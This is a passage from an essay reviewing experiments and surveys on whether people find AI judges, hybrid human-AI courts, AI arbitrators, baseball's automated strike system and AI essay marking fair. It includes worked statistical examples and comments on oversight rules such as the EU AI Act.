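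An algorithm that hears John and reasons clearly scores about the same as a human judge who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It works only against a low standard of human justice, because when the human judge also holds a hearing and reasons clearly, the gap doesn't close. It looks slightly wider, though that could be chance. But plenty of human rulings do come without a hearing or a clear explanation, and Chen and colleagues suggest that AI judges might be cheap enough to offer both. (Their discussion calls this a result about sentencing, but the second experiment tested only bail.)

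### Why the advantage may not be irreducible

A hearing raised the algorithm's rating by 0.23 points and the human judge's by 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance, so readers didn't treat being heard as something only a human judge can offer. They may have been content with a listener that has no empathy, or they may have believed the story's description of the algorithm as able to assess emotions.

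The other evidence comes from a mediation analysis. After rating fairness, participants estimated how often the decision-maker was right and rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he'd had a good chance to speak. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the bail gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, about understanding for 12% and about the chance to speak for 2%, which leaves about 30% unexplained.

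Chen and colleagues call accuracy and thoroughness "hard" factors and the other two "soft" factors, where humans are more likely to have an advantage that machines can't copy. People's views of the hard factors could change as AI improves. So they conclude that the public may not think human judges have an irreducible advantage, and that the gap could close or even reverse.

This is plausible, but the line between hard and soft is not sharp. A reader who doubts that the algorithm considered all the relevant facts may be thinking of John's family, who depend on his income, which is the familiar complaint that machines miss the individual case. The question about speaking was unlikely to favour either judge, since the story had already said whether John got a hearing. And because people rated fairness first, some may have lowered their accuracy ratings to match. The accuracy result is still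 striking, because the story gave both judges "a very high degree of accuracy" and readers believed it less of the algorithm.

### Consistency or empathy

Chen and colleagues measured whether people thought the judge understood John, but didn't vary this. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025) reports an experiment that varied it directly, with 793 students in Zurich and Lucerne. They read about an AI that decides without human help whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The versions differed in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and in whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim and let this influence its decision. Most students rated how permissible it would be to use each of the four versions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

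The paper describes two competing ideals of justice. Mechanical objectivity is the impersonal application of rules, and empathic understanding is the capacity to share other people's feelings and motives. Its example is a parking ticket for someone who came back three minutes late because she was helping a friend find her keys. Mechanical objectivity requires her to pay like everyone else, since letting her off would be special treatment, while empathic understanding makes fining her seem heartless.

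Empathy and consistency both made the AI more acceptable, and empathy had the larger effect on average. The students had also rated how much they value connections with other people. Empathy had nearly twice the effect among students one standard deviation above average on this scale as among those one standard deviation below. Students low on the scale gave empathy and consistency about equal weight. Students who liked new technology were more accepting of the AI overall, but consistency didn't matter more to them than to other students.

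This is better evidence than a mediation analysis that people hold a lack of empathy against AI judges, because the experiment assigned the empathy. The result is compatible with the 12% that understanding accounted for in the bail case. The students weighed empathy against consistency, and since a perfectly consistent algorithm can still be wrong every time, they didn't have to choose between an empathic AI and an accurate one.

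No version had a human judge, so the experiment can't show how much of the fairness gap empathy would close. Students who see all four versions may also pay more attention to the differences than someone who meets a single AI judge would. The students had to accept that the AI could empathise, but a court can't stipulate this, and few of the people who heard HealthComp's expressive voice in 2018 seem to have believed it could feel. The paper warns that adding emotional cues to an AI without feelings could amount to manipulation.

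### A judge without doubt

People may also think machines lack something other than empathy. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 2,664 people predicted what a human judge and a computer judge would do. In the first four, a bus has killed a woman's dog and the Blue Bus Company is on trial. The only evidence is either a base rate, such as the company running 85% of the buses in the area, or a witness who says the bus was blue and can tell the companies' buses apart 85% of the time.

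In earlier research, people thought the company was equally likely to be responsible with either kind of evidence, but they were much more willing to find it guilty when the evidence came from a witness. English and colleagues expected participants to predict that the human judge would follow this pattern and that the computer would treat both kinds of evidence alike.

The first four experiments didn't support this, because participants thought the computer was more likely to convict regardless of the evidence. In one of them, the average prediction on a 7-point scale was 5.30 for the computer and 4.61 for the human judge, while participants who imagined themselves as the judge gave 4.36. The fifth experiment replaced the bus with a taxi that had either run a woman over or rushed an injured woman to hospital. People again expected the computer to act on uncertain evidence more readily than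 a human would, and the difference was larger for punishing the taxi company (0.88 points) than for rewarding it (0.50).

The original prediction held only in the last two experiments, and in the sixth it depended on how the case was presented. Participants who read plain text expected the computer to treat the witness and the base rate alike. Those who saw a cartoon of the judges expected it to favour the witness, as a human would. English and colleagues suspect that the cartoon made the story feel like fiction, where human-like computers are normal.

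They suggest that people think a computer can't feel uncertain, so nothing holds it back when the evidence is weak. A claimant with a weak case might therefore prefer the computer. The capacity for doubt is different from compassion, and criminal courts rely on it heavily because they must not convict if there is reasonable doubt. The belief that computers lack this capacity might explain why John Smith's readers thought the algorithm less accurate and less thorough than it was in the story. That link is a guess, because English and colleagues asked for predictions, not approval.

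### Divorce before an algorithm

John Smith's readers judged someone else's case, but in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 1,822 Americans in two experiments to imagine their own divorce. In the scenario, they and their partner have agreed to separate, and either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI will handle the case. Some people read a simple version, while others read one with technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, or emotional ones, such as the partner's mental health problems.

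| Measure | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 9 (first experiment) | 6.64 | 5.71 |
| Trust, 1 to 9 (second experiment) | 6.58 | 5.65 |
| Willingness to submit the case, 1 to 11 (first) | 8.39 | 5.61 |
| Willingness to submit the case, 1 to 11 (second) | 8.30 | 5.36 |

The trust gap is about 12% of its scale, slightly more than the bail gap as a share of its scale. The willingness gap is nearly 30%, although participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. People may be stricter when the case is their own, or asking what they would do may reveal reluctance that a fairness rating doesn't capture. Yalcin and colleagues didn't test which beliefs explained the reluctance.

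Across these experiments and a third, with 3,039 participants in total, trust in human and algorithmic judges differed by 0.6 standard deviations. The kind of complication in a case also affected trust, but far less than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. Yalcin and colleagues stress that trust in the algorithm drops when the case is emotionally complex, which fits the idea that machines lack feeling.

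In the second experiment, emotional complications lowered trust in both the human judge and the algorithm, so they may not have widened the gap between the two. The clearer difference was that technical complications lowered trust in the human but not in the algorithm, perhaps because people expect machines to be good at technical matters such as mortgages. The kind of complication did not affect how much the algorithm discouraged people from going to court.

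### Mock jurors in Japan

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, expected the human judge to have an advantage in emotional cases too. In Japan, citizens called lay judges decide verdicts and sentences together with professional judges, and the researchers imagined a trial in which these citizens hear from both a judge and an AI. They ran two experiments in December 2023, with 1,735 and 1,731 people.

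In the first, a woman has strangled her sleeping husband. Some participants read that he had beaten her regularly, and others that he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. In the second, a man has killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. The judge and the AI always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own decision from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

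The facts of the case strongly affected the average, which was 3.43 for the beaten wife and 5.20 for the wife who was fed up, and 3.64 and 5.98 for the two sons. Which adviser recommended prison made no reliable difference in either experiment, even where there were reasons for mercy.

Does this mean that jurors deferred to the AI as much as to the judge? Suppose the judge's recommendation moves a juror's rating *j* points towards it, the AI's moves it *a* points, and *b* is the rating the juror would give on the facts alone. When the judge recommends prison and the AI doesn't, the rating is *b* + *j* − *a*. When they swap, it is *b* − *j* + *a*. The difference is

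2(*j* − *a*).

This difference is zero if jurors give both recommendations equal weight, and also if they ignore both. No jurors decided the case without advice, so the experiments don't show which happened. The results are still evidence against a strong preference for the judge's opinion over the AI's.

Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data from both experiments with a method that tests whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The effect of swapping the judge and the AI passed this test in the first experiment, but the result for the second was inconclusive. The analyses cover 787 and 860 people, because they exclude the roughly half of each sample that failed at least one of three questions about the details of the story. Those who remained may be unusually careful readers, who attend more to the facts and less to who recommended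 what.

### Why the results differ

Watamura and colleagues suggest that people may value an AI's objectivity especially highly in criminal trials, which could offset their dislike of AI judges. They admit that this doesn't fit other experiments well. The gap also appeared in John Smith's sentencing, which was a criminal matter.

Familiarity with AI may also explain the different results, since the Japanese experiments took place a year after ChatGPT appeared and the American ones before it. But exposure alone doesn't seem to remove the gap, because the 2026 paper on mitigating the human-AI fairness gap found it again. Watamura and colleagues also suspect that journals publish fewer studies that find no aversion. This could make aversion seem more common than it is, but it doesn't explain why the two Japanese experiments found none. Differences between the countries may matter too, but no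 experiment covered here gave the same story to both American and Japanese participants.

The two sets of studies most likely got different results because they gave the AI different roles. In the American experiments the algorithm decided the case, while in the Japanese ones the participant decided and could ignore the AI's advice. Most people likewise accepted HealthComp as an adviser but not as the decider. The Japanese results are therefore encouraging for AI advice to jurors, but they provide little evidence about whether people would accept an AI as the judge.

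Even so, empathy may matter when a machine is the judge. Watamura and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, which used clips of a trial. People trusted a robot judge that showed empathy for the defendant as much as they trusted a human one, which agrees with the Swiss result.

### Does a mistaken sense of unfairness count?

If people rate AI judges as less fair because they mistakenly believe these judges are less accurate, should courts still give weight to the ratings?

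It isn't clear how often people are wrong about AI judges. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a large language model on cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did. Its rulings closely resembled those of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. The paper concludes that whether AI will replace judges may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

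*Man and machine* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on predictions about defendants. Human judges struggle especially with high-risk defendants and give too much weight to whatever stands out. But one comparison found that the recommendations of the PSA, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, misclassified more people than judges did on their own and were needlessly harsh about cash bail. Doubts about AI's accuracy are therefore reasonable for some tasks but not others.

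Where public doubt about AI judges is mistaken, there is a good case for ignoring it. If people found trials less fair when a woman presided because they believed women can't reason about law, the right response would be to correct that belief, not to remove women from the bench. The comparison is imperfect, because removing a woman from the bench wrongs her, while keeping an AI off it probably doesn't wrong the AI. But excluding the AI may wrong litigants who would have had a quicker or more accurate ruling.

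The reply is that a court's legitimacy depends on what citizens accept, because a court can settle disputes only if the losers go along with its rulings. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. If people defy an AI's rulings or stay out of its court, as many of Yalcin and colleagues' participants seemed inclined to, its accuracy is of little use, whatever the reason for their distrust. *Algorithms in the court* quotes a related view, that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy by showing that it can decide fairly. On that view, today's distrust is a reason to wait and gather evidence, but not necessarily to rule out AI judges permanently.

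A second version of the reply rests on what adjudication is, not on public opinion. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that the defining feature of adjudication is that the parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. If a machine can't respond to reasons, then on Fuller's account its rulings aren't adjudication, even if everyone is happy with them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) likewise holds that legitimacy depends on a fair process as well as good reasoning, and treats appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

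The version that does rely on opinion has a problem, because people can be led to think an unfair procedure is fair. Chen and colleagues worry about this "false consciousness". A court could hold long hearings that never change the outcome, or give soothing but untrue explanations, and its fairness ratings would probably rise. Few people would call such a court legitimate. But if mistaken approval can't make a court legitimate, it's unclear why mistaken disapproval should make one illegitimate. A defender can answer that legitimacy requires both real fairness and public acceptance, so a distrusted AI court would fall short even if it were fair.

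That answer would also count against some human procedures. The human arbitrator in the camera case scored 3.59, below both the algorithm that denied bail (4.22) and the one that sentenced John to fifteen years (4.42). The stories differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but if low ratings disqualify a procedure, they count more heavily against private arbitration than against AI judges. Chen and colleagues point out that AI judges might raise felt fairness overall by letting more people bring disputes to a public court.

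Acceptance of AI judges may also differ between groups. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that AI judges may be trusted more in countries where people distrust the courts. Keeping human judges because the average citizen prefers them could therefore go against the wishes of people who would rather have an AI judge.

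No participant in these experiments had to decide whether to obey a ruling, so the claim that AI judges would weaken compliance is an inference from research on human courts. The case for waiting is also stronger for some parts of the gap than for others. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness made up more than half of the gap in the bail case, and a court could answer them by publishing data on the quality of its AI's rulings. Some of the unexplained 30% may simply be a preference for a human judge. That preference isn't a factual claim, so it can't be mistaken, and voters may act on it as they do on other preferences, though some people would then wait longer for their cases to be heard.

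## Courts, arbitration and baseball where a human keeps a role

A court that wants to respect a preference for human judges could have judges decide cases with some help from software, or let software decide and have a judge sign the result. Both keep a human in the process, but only the first makes much use of a human's feeling, conscience or eye for the individual case. People who think judging requires those faculties should object to the second, but it may not bother people who just want a human involved, perhaps so that somebody is accountable for the ruling.

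### A judge who barely looks

The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues come close to testing which of these options people want. Their 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, the three kinds of case that John Smith lost. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm or a hybrid in which the human had the final say.

A seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study with more than 4,800 observations. Each participant read about a human court, a hybrid court or a court run by an algorithm alone. In the human and hybrid courts, the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly, which made five versions in total.

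The hybrid court closed the human-AI fairness gap completely, even when the human judge gave the algorithm's recommendation minimal scrutiny. If people want a human faculty at work, fairness ratings should instead have risen with how closely the judge studied the case.

Studies that are too small often find no gap because they can't detect one, but this one was large. If the 4,800 observations came from different people and were spread evenly, each version had about 960. The same rule of thumb as before (16 ÷ *d*² people per group) then gives

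*d* = √(16 ÷ 960) ≈ 0.13.

The experiment would probably have detected a remaining gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one.

This is a problem for the three-step argument, because a judge hardly uses any special faculty in a brief review. If the algorithm's court had seemed unfair because nobody in it could feel compassion or weigh the particular case, a judge's brief review should not have made it seem as fair as a human court.

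One defense of the argument is that people do care about the human faculty but are content to have it available when needed, much as swimmers want a lifeguard even though most days nobody needs rescuing. Participants may assume that a judge would notice anything badly wrong even in a quick review.

The design may also have hidden a preference for thorough review. Each participant saw only one court, so a "brief" review may not have sounded especially brief. HealthComp's better record likewise persuaded people only when they saw it beside the doctor's. Participants who read about a thorough judge and a hasty one side by side might well prefer the thorough one. But litigants rarely get such a comparison, so the result may still be a good guide to how they would react.

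The accountability explanation doesn't depend on any uniquely human faculty. A defendant can blame even a hasty judge, complain about him or appeal against his ruling. An experiment could test this explanation by adding a sixth court, in which an algorithm decides alone and a named official is responsible for its mistakes. If that court also scored as high as the human one, this would suggest that people care more about having someone answer for the decision than about who makes it.

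Under either explanation, the practical worry is that nominal oversight may make a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate, which Chen and colleagues call human-washing. A judge who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If the public rates this court as highly as one where judges study every file, complaints about fairness won't make it slow down. Nominal review also arises more easily than a hearing that never changes the outcome, because a busy court can drift into it without anyone intending to deceive.

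### Who was not reassured

The hybrid court closed the gap between the algorithm's court and the human one completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, that gap was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

These two findings fit together if Black participants have less faith in human judges. Someone who expects a judge to be prejudiced loses less when an algorithm takes over, and gains less when a judge reviews its work. Black liberals may also suspect that the algorithm learned from biased records and that a quick check won't fix that. These explanations are guesses, since the published summaries describe the pattern but not the reasons for it.

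Beliefs about what machines lack, such as a conscience, don't easily explain why the reassurance people get from a judge varies with their race and politics, unless those beliefs also differ between the groups. Distrust of institutions is known to differ between them. The result therefore gives some support to the rival explanation that people are judging whoever runs the system.

It also matters for policy, because Black Americans go to prison at much higher rates than White Americans. A court that adopted minimal review because the average rating stayed high would rely on the approval of people less likely to appear before it.

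### Judges who use AI to read the papers

Christopher McNall, a judge in the British tribunal that hears tax disputes, disclosed in a ruling that he had used AI to summarise documents. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate and had not used AI for legal research. "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," he wrote. He described judgement as the "evaluative faculty" of weighing the arguments, and said it had been entirely his.

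McNall divided the work as the folk theory would, leaving the reading to the machine and keeping the weighing for himself. He also took responsibility by name, so his statement would satisfy people who want accountability as well as those who want a human faculty involved in the decision.

Other British judges work in a similar way. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, training materials encourage immigration judges to use AI to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence and build timelines. The AI can also list the issues in dispute. A record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals puts obvious pressure on the tribunals to save time. Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested that people might come to prefer machine justice because it would be much quicker and cheaper.

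The American results suggest that the public should be comfortable with all this, since these judges do far more than glance at a recommendation. But in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a policy brief for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) concludes from British evidence that even modest assistance from AI makes a process seem less fair and transparent to the public. Sargeant calls this evidence limited, and notes that in some studies from other countries, groups who distrust the existing system see AI as a chance to make it fairer.

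A summary does damage that a recommendation doesn't, possibly because it replaces a different part of the judge's work. A judge who receives a recommendation can still read the whole file. A judge who reads a summary may never see the letter or medical note that makes one asylum claim unlike the others, and noticing such things is a large part of what people mean by an eye for the individual case. If this is right, people care whether the judge uses the faculty, and the hybrid experiments did not detect this because a judge who reviews a recommendation still seems to be looking at the case. Researchers could test this by giving the same judge either an AI summary or an AI recommendation and comparing the ratings.

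Alternatively, the word "summary" may make people think of a judge cutting corners. They might object just as much to a summary written by an overworked clerk.

### Reasons and respect

Courts usually answer doubts about fairness by giving reasons. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested whether this works for AI-assisted rulings. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, a second was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Ratings were on seven-point scales.

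| Measure | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

Confidence that the process is reliable rose by 1.4 points, nearly three times the half-point gap John Smith found between human and algorithmic judges, although the two studies asked different questions. Even with an explanation, people's confidence was still close to the scale's midpoint of 4, and they leaned towards appealing.

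In the researchers' analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. A written explanation seems to have been enough to convey respect, which might seem to require another person. However, the researchers varied the explanations and only measured respect, so the analysis doesn't establish that feeling respected caused the trust.

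Every ruling in the study involved AI, so the study can't show whether people trust an explained AI-assisted ruling as much as an ordinary one. An explanation might increase trust in a human judge's ruling just as much. The drop in appeals is good only if the rulings are sound, because courts correct mistakes through appeals. An explanation doesn't help people if it makes them accept a wrong ruling as readily as a right one.

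A larger German experiment did compare human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people three stories about government offices. An Afghan asylum seeker wants to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wants a bilingual daycare place for her three-year-old, and a graduate in business psychology applies for a master's programme in psychology. Either a human or an automated system decides, and the decision comes with one of five kinds of explanation:

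- no reasons at all
- an empty statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria, without applying them to the person
- the criteria and how this person's case led to the result
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result

Henning and Langenbach found the usual gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Decisions seemed fairer when the reasons addressed the person's own case than when they were more abstract or absent. Case-specific reasons also helped the automated system more than the human, so the gap narrowed and in some cases effectively closed.

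Human presence can't have closed the gap, because no human took part in the automated decisions. The participants apparently wanted to know that somebody or something had dealt with the particular case, and a machine could show that it had. This is what uniqueness neglect predicts. The result also counts against the stronger belief that machines can never attend to the individual, because a few specific sentences overcame much of the reluctance.

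Daycare places and university admissions are less serious than prison, however, and the researchers wrote the reasons in the stories to explain the decision clearly and accurately. A real system might produce a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its result.

### What the law asks of the human

According to the preamble of the EU's AI Act, AI tools can support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and final decision-making must remain a "human-driven activity". A preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The binding rules for AI that judges use to administer justice are the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include such AI, as *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* explains. Providers must test a high-risk system and assess its risks before they sell it.

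The Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A judge who signs 200 recommendations a day would have trouble meeting that standard, though the public might still be satisfied.

People affected by some high-risk decisions also have a right to an explanation. Henning and Langenbach quote a draft that entitled people to a meaningful account of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. They point out that the provision doesn't specify how to give this explanation. Their results suggest that the type of explanation matters a great deal, since a general description of the criteria reassured people less than reasons about their own case.

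The rules would treat a court's own AI mediator as high-risk, but not a chatbot that a tenant consults about an eviction, even though the tenant could also lose the case because of the chatbot's bad advice.

British judicial guidance likewise treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but little is known about whether this oversight works. The full review behind Sargeant's brief, the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), identified 45 AI tools in use or in development in the justice system of England and Wales. According to their developers, 10 have no human review of outputs. Another 17 have a stated human check, and the position is unclear for the remaining 18. These figures reflect what developers intended, not what users do. Only 7 of the tools have any public evaluation, and no evaluation of a deployed UK tool examined whether human oversight worked in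 practice.

Sargeant lists reasons why human review might not be real. Checking takes time, people with heavy workloads may not be able to keep it up, and they tend to trust a machine's output too readily. The law depends on what the human does, but most participants in the hybrid experiments rated the court the same whether the human did a lot or a little. Somebody other than the public will therefore have to check whether the review is real.

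### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the parties to a contract agree to have a private judge, called an arbitrator, settle their dispute, and the arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them. Because arbitration requires the parties' agreement, it shows what people choose when they are free to refuse a machine, which vignette experiments cannot do.

The American Arbitration Association, which has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, opened an AI arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025. AAA-ICDR (2025), its announcement, limits the system to cases with two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by a law firm, gives more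 detail on the procedure. A case goes through these steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the AI arbitrator, either in their contract or after the dispute has begun.
2. They submit their documents.
3. The AI writes a summary of the case.
4. The parties check the summary and say what it has misunderstood or left out.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, and confirms the structure of the award.
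6. The AI applies a standard set of rules and the reasoning of past awards to the facts and proposes an outcome.
7. The human arbitrator checks its reasoning and accuracy, revises it if necessary, and authorises the final award.

The fourth step is the most unusual, since few human judges show the parties a draft of their understanding and ask whether it is right. This step gives the parties something like the hearing that raised the ratings of John Smith's algorithm. It also addresses the fear that a machine will miss what is particular to a case, because a party can point out a missing fact before the decision.

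The association plainly expects people to want a human, and Quinn Emanuel reports that it acknowledges no one would trust an arbitrator that gave an answer two seconds after someone pressed a button. Sceptics in the field argue that weighing evidence, judging whether a witness is credible and reaching a just result all take uniquely human judgement. But the association began with disputes that need these abilities least. They have no witnesses to assess, and compassion rarely matters when construction companies argue about an invoice.

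By March 2026, about four months after the launch, the AI arbitrator had not issued a single award. It would be easy to take this as proof that people reject machine judges when the case is their own. The figure is weak evidence for that, mainly because both sides must agree. Suppose 30% of construction firms would happily use the system, and that willingness on one side of a dispute has nothing to do with willingness on the other. Then both sides are willing in only

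0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of disputes. A tool that nearly a third of firms liked would go unused in more than nine disputes out of ten.

Willingness to use the AI probably falls further once a dispute has begun. The association claims that its system takes at least 20 to 25% less time than ordinary documents-only arbitration and costs 35 to 45% less. A contractor waiting for payment would like a faster decision, but the client who owes the money may not. If one side proposes the AI, the other may also wonder what that side knows. Firms can avoid this by agreeing in advance, but contracts signed before November 2025 are unlikely to mention the system, and later ones may not lead to disputes for years.

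Lawyers also usually make the choice, and they have reasons for caution that don't depend on any belief about what machines lack. A lawyer who recommends a new procedure and loses has to explain it to the client. No award had yet shown how the system decides, so every firm had a reason to wait for another to try it first.

Better evidence may come from two other sources. The first is whether parties start writing clauses that require a human arbitrator, a question Quinn Emanuel raises. The AI arbitrator is already optional, so such a clause would only keep a firm from changing its mind later, and writing one would show a real preference. The second is the Resolution Simulator the association has introduced, which predicts an outcome from one party's documents and binds nobody. A firm can use it without anyone else's consent, so its popularity would mainly reflect whether firms think the machine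 reasons well, and would be weak evidence of whether they would let it decide.

Because a human must approve every award, heavy use of the AI arbitrator would be further evidence only that people accept a hybrid procedure. It wouldn't show how much work they expect the human to do, or settle whether they accept AI as a judge.

### Baseball, where the machine has the last word

In Major League Baseball (MLB), by contrast, the human decides first. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over the plate. Since the 2026 season, the pitcher, catcher or batter has been able to challenge that decision, and a camera-based system called Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) then makes the final decision.

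Where a ball went is also purely a question of fact, which takes no conscience to judge, so the folk theory predicts little resistance. Yet enthusiasm was modest before the season. The Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026) surveyed 1,536 American adults in early March and compared the results with two earlier polls.

| Date | Question | All adults | MLB fans |
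|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Would you like to see the system implemented? | 34% | 47% |
| October 2025 | Are you looking forward to seeing it implemented? | 28% | 45% |
| March 2026 | Same as October | 22% | 42% |

Seton Hall reported a drop of 12 points among all adults in a year and concluded that support was waning. But the first question differs from the other two. Someone can approve of a rule change without looking forward to it, so part of the 12-point drop may come from the wording. Only the last two polls are comparable, and they show a drop of 6 points among adults and 3 among fans. The March 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3 points for the whole sample. If the October poll had about the same, the margin for the difference between them is

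√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The 6-point fall among adults is therefore probably real. The 3-point fall among fans could easily be chance, especially as they were only part of the sample. The March poll also mentioned a broadcast delay of five to nine seconds just before asking people whether they looked forward to the system, which may have made their answers less favorable.

YouGov (2025) asked 4,836 adults on 2 October 2025 whether they supported or opposed letting players challenge calls to a system "that some are calling a robot umpire". The five answers drew 11%, 20%, 12%, 11% and 46%. If they follow the usual order, from strong support through strong opposition to "not sure", 31% were in favour, 23% against and nearly half had no opinion. That fits Seton Hall's 28% from the same month. It also suggests that many of those who weren't looking forward to the system didn't care about it,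 so a low share of enthusiasts can reflect indifference more than aversion.

In the March poll, 73% of MLB fans agreed with the statement "I accept human error as part of MLB umpiring". Among all adults the figure was 54%. This sounds like an affection for human judgement that no camera could replace, but accepting something is different from wanting it. A fan may put up with bad calls as commuters put up with late trains. The answers themselves show that many fans felt both ways. If 73% accept human error and 42% look forward to the machine, then at least

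73 + 42 − 100 = 15%

of fans hold both views.

Fans were less supportive of expanding the machine's role. When asked whether baseball should review every pitch, as college football reviews its plays, 31% agreed and 45% disagreed. Reviewing every pitch would catch more mistakes, so fans who cared only about accuracy should have agreed. Some of the 45% may want the umpire to keep the job. Others may have pictured a game that stops after every pitch, which was a reasonable way to read the question.

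Where fans prefer a human umpire, the reason can't be a belief that calling strikes takes feeling or conscience. Fans may enjoy arguments over calls, or admire a catcher who can make a near miss look like a strike, a skill that matters less once a batter can have a call checked by camera. These are reasons to keep humans in a game people watch for pleasure, and few would apply to a bail hearing.

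Both polls took place before the first regular-season game under the new rule, when most people had only heard about the system. If unfamiliarity was the main thing limiting enthusiasm, enthusiasm should have grown over a season of challenges.

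## AI marking of students' work

Schools and universities that use AI for marking mostly have the software suggest a mark and a teacher check it, whereas in baseball the umpire makes the call and a machine can correct it. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents Britain's largest exam boards, allows AI in essay marking as long as it isn't "the sole marker", according to Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*.

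That rule makes sense only if the human adds something. Students mostly think a human does, but a large experiment with Greek teachers suggests that teachers check less thoroughly than students might hope.

### What students would give up for a human marker

A choice experiment can show what students would give up to have a human marker, which a survey question about their preference does not. In *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, a University of Melbourne study, 340 students chose repeatedly between ways of having their work assessed. The options differed in who marked the work (a human, an AI alone or a hybrid of the two), whether the marking recognised creativity, whether there was objective evidence of its reliability, how it aggregated feedback, and how quickly results came back.

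Because the options differ in several ways at once, researchers need many choices to infer how much each feature matters to students. For example, a student who keeps choosing the hybrid even when it is slower must care more about the marker than about speed. Researchers usually give each version of a feature a score, add up the scores for each option, and use a statistical model to find the scores that best reproduce the students' choices.

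Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hybrid marker scores 1.0, a human 0.5 and an AI alone −1.5. Recognising creativity scores 0.6 and ignoring it −0.6. Results in two days score 0.2 and results in three weeks −0.2. A fast AI that recognises creativity then totals

−1.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.7,

while a slow hybrid that ignores creativity totals 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. The chance that a student picks the AI depends on the difference between the totals, which is 0.9:

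1 ÷ (1 + e^0.9) ≈ 29%.

A feature's weight is the distance between its best and worst scores. Here that is 2.5 for the marker, 1.2 for creativity and 0.4 for speed, so the marker carries 61% of the total. (Weights also depend on what is on offer. If the slowest option took a year, speed would look far more important.)

In the real experiment, too, the type of marker mattered most. Students consistently preferred the hybrid of human and AI and strongly rejected AI alone, so an unaided human ranked somewhere in between. Recognition of creativity and evidence of reliability each also had a large effect, while aggregated feedback and speed mattered less. *Human Oversight and Acceptance of AI-Assisted Assessment Among University Students*, by Daronkola, Sadeghi and colleagues, describes the same experiment and adds that speed mattered more when students imagined studying only to meet a requirement.

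The weight students gave to creativity fits the folk theory, since people often say machines lack creativity. Their preference for hybrid marking fits less well, because students who thought AI had nothing to contribute should have ranked human-only marking first. The features varied separately, so worries about creativity or reliability alone can't explain the rejection of AI-only marking, unless students disbelieved the scenario. They may have, and Daronkola and colleagues caution that describing a marker as "reliable" only assures students that it is, without showing that anyone has checked.

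### The marker or the mark

*Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems* (Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 228 South Korean college students, who showed the usual reluctance to accept AI as a judge and rated professors as fairer. This reluctance was weaker among students who were unhappy with the current marking system, especially when they received a low grade. Students who received high grades still preferred professors, even if they were unhappy with the system.

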